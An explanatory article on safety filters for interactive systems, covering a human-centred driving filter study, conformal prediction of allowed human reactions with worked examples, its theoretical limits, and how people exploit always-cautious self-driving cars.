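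The human-centred filter intervened 30.3% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its changes to the driver's input were smaller, averaging 0.184 compared with 0.305 on the paper's measure. Drivers who had it left the track significantly less often than those without help, and their total failure rate was close to zero. The two filters didn't differ significantly on safety, but drivers with the human-centred filter felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied than those with the last-resort filter. An effective filter can still surprise the person it protects. Drivers rated the last-resort filter's help as significantly less predictable than the unassisted group rated the help they imagined they might be getting.

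Neither filter reduced collisions by a statistically significant amount. One likely reason is that Oh and colleagues deliberately didn't train the filter against a worst-case opponent, one who wants to crash. Such an opponent can swerve into any car alongside, so a filter that allowed for every possible reaction would never let anyone overtake.

The study's filter also sat between the driver and the car, so it could correct any mistake the driver made with the wheel or pedals. A chatbot filter doesn't have that advantage, because it can change what the child reads but can't take the bowl out of the microwave. In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, an article for Princeton's AI Lab, d'Oleire Uquillas suggests the driving filter's approach for surgical robots, drones and household devices, where the machine can also override the user's actions.

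### Finding the allowed reactions in data

Somebody still has to decide which reactions to allow. One way is to calculate the set of allowed reactions from observations using conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces sets meant to contain the true outcome at a chosen rate.

Suppose a self-driving car predicts where pedestrians will walk, and its developers have recorded how far off the prediction was for 99 of them. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, say 1 metre. The next pedestrian then has at least a 90% chance of staying within 1 metre of the predicted path. The developers need no theory of how pedestrians decide where to walk, but the next pedestrian must come from the same source as the other 99.

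An interactive system breaks that condition. If the car learns that it can pass pedestrians more closely, it drives differently, and pedestrians react differently to it. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Their solution is to change the car's driving in stages and add a buffer each time:

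new radius = radius measured under the current driving + most that the change in driving could add

The second term depends on how much the car's plan changes and how strongly pedestrians can react to the change. The plan depends on the new radius, so the developers have to work out the two together. Suppose the car currently keeps to a radius of 2 metres, the measured radius is 1 metre, and each metre of change in the radius can shift pedestrians' paths by up to half a metre. The new radius is then 1.33 metres, because reducing it from 2 to 1.33 could add at most 0.33 metres to the measured 1 metre. At the next stage the developers measure again and can probably reduce the radius further.

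In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, this method kept the pedestrian inside the predicted region at least the intended 90% of the time while the region shrank. With recalibration but no buffer, the pedestrian was hardly ever inside the region in the early stages. Calibrating only once produced a smaller region that almost never contained the pedestrian's path.

In a second simulation, a small drone flew among five others, and none of the methods led to a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions on the assumption that every drone would do the same, so they reacted little when the first drone flew differently. Cooperative partners can make a weak method look safe, just as cooperative simulated customers can make a weak assistant look safe.

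The guarantee assumes that the developers start with a radius known to be safe and have a valid limit on how strongly people react. In a related approach, Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate after every change until both sides' behaviour settles, which is certain to happen only if each side reacts weakly enough to the other. In their simulations, success rates improved by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses calibration to choose the policy itself and keep its risk under control. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt the method of adding a buffer at each update for teams of robots.

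There is also a limit to what any such method can guarantee. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses a number, L, to measure how strongly behaviour shifts when a predictor changes. In the paper's lending example, L is the effect of a loan on someone's chance of default multiplied by how tightly applicants bunch around the bank's credit threshold. If a loan changes the chance of default by 20 percentage points and applicants are bunched at most 2.5 times as densely as they would be if spread evenly, L is 0.5.

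They prove that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee a useful prediction set in every such environment, however much data it collects. It must either miss its target in some of them or fall back on a set that says anything could happen. Below 1, the amount of data needed grows by a factor of about

1 / (1 − L)²

which is 4 when L is 0.5 and 100 when L is 0.9. The impossibility result covers the worst environment with a given L, so a particular application could turn out to be easier.

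It isn't clear what L would be for people using a chat assistant, or how to measure a prediction error. For a pedestrian, the error is a distance in metres, but there is no obvious distance between the replies "no" and "is there anything later?"

A set with 90% coverage also leaves out up to 10% of what happens. In the popcorn example, a set containing only the glass bowl has 95% coverage, so a filter that used it would approve "Use a bowl". A set with 95% coverage could leave out every reaction from a group that makes up 2% of users. To be sure of including a reaction that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, developers would need 99.99% coverage, and the standard formula needs at least 9,999 recorded cases to give a finite answer at that level. Conformal prediction works well for setting a margin for ordinary variation, but it can't replace thinking about rare reactions.

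### When the set is too wide

If developers allowed for every reaction they could think of, the filter could reject useful advice. Suppose they include a child who reads "not metal" and uses a metal bowl anyway. Both pieces of advice in the table would then have a worst case of −1, so the filter would have to reject both and use its fallback, perhaps telling the child to wait for an adult or eat something cold. Children who would heed the warning wouldn't get the popcorn advice either.

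Bajcsy and Fisac reply that the set of reactions should depend on the situation. It could leave out reckless behaviour, such as a person knowingly doing something harmful. That seems reasonable for an adult who has understood the warning, but less so for a child. When the user could be either, the assistant has to allow for a child.

They also suggest using language models to generate possible reactions. The simulator can be less accurate for this than for training, because a reaction only has to appear once to enter the set, and it doesn't matter if the simulator produces it far too often or too rarely. But simulators that are more cooperative than people may never produce some of the awkward reactions. An adversary trained to cause failures should find more of them, though it will also find some that no real person would have. Deciding which to keep again requires someone to judge what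 people are likely to do.

### When people take advantage of caution

A set of reactions that is wide enough at first can also become too narrow as people get used to the system. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (2022) that drivers who realize self-driving cars always give way will start cutting in front of them, which makes the road more dangerous for everyone.

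They model this as a game in which a driver and a self-driving car can each be cautious or aggressive. Over time, drivers do more of whatever has worked well for them. Zhang and colleagues simulated two vehicles meeting on a narrow road, with settings that represent four types of interaction. These are the results for the first type:

| Driver and car | Driver's reward | Risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|
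| Both cautious | 65.51 | 0.00078 |
| Driver aggressive, car cautious | 96.80 | 0.00109 |
| Driver cautious, car aggressive | 17.93 | 0.00109 |
| Both aggressive | −69.23 | 0.00147 |

If the car is always cautious, a driver does better by being aggressive. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their model all drivers eventually become aggressive. The risk is then about 40% higher than if both sides were cautious.

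Their alternative is to adjust how often the car gives way so that drivers have a reason to be considerate. With the figures in the table, drivers do better by being cautious as long as the car gives way less than about 74% of the time. If it gives way 73% of the time, drivers become cautious and the risk settles at about 0.00086. This is lower than the risk when the car always gives way, even though the car is sometimes aggressive.

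The argument applies only to some situations. In two of the four types, the risk is lowest when one side is cautious and the other aggressive. On a narrow road with falling rocks, this quickly settles who goes first. In fast traffic, slowing down to let someone in can make a crash more likely. Always giving way is then the safest policy, even after drivers have learned to exploit it. The model also assumes that drivers care about their own immediate reward and ignore small risks of a crash. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people exploited bots that always cooperated, but they tested their own model only in simulation.

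If the set of reactions that the safety filter allows for includes cutting in, the theorem still holds after every driver has started doing it. But developers may have left it out if they based the set on how people drove before learning that the car would give way. The theorem also guarantees only that the interaction stays out of the failure set. The risk short of failure, and the burden on other people, may still change. If an airline's assistant always holds a seat for anyone who might otherwise be stranded, some customers will learn to hold three seats and decide later. None of them comes to any harm, but other people may be unable to book.
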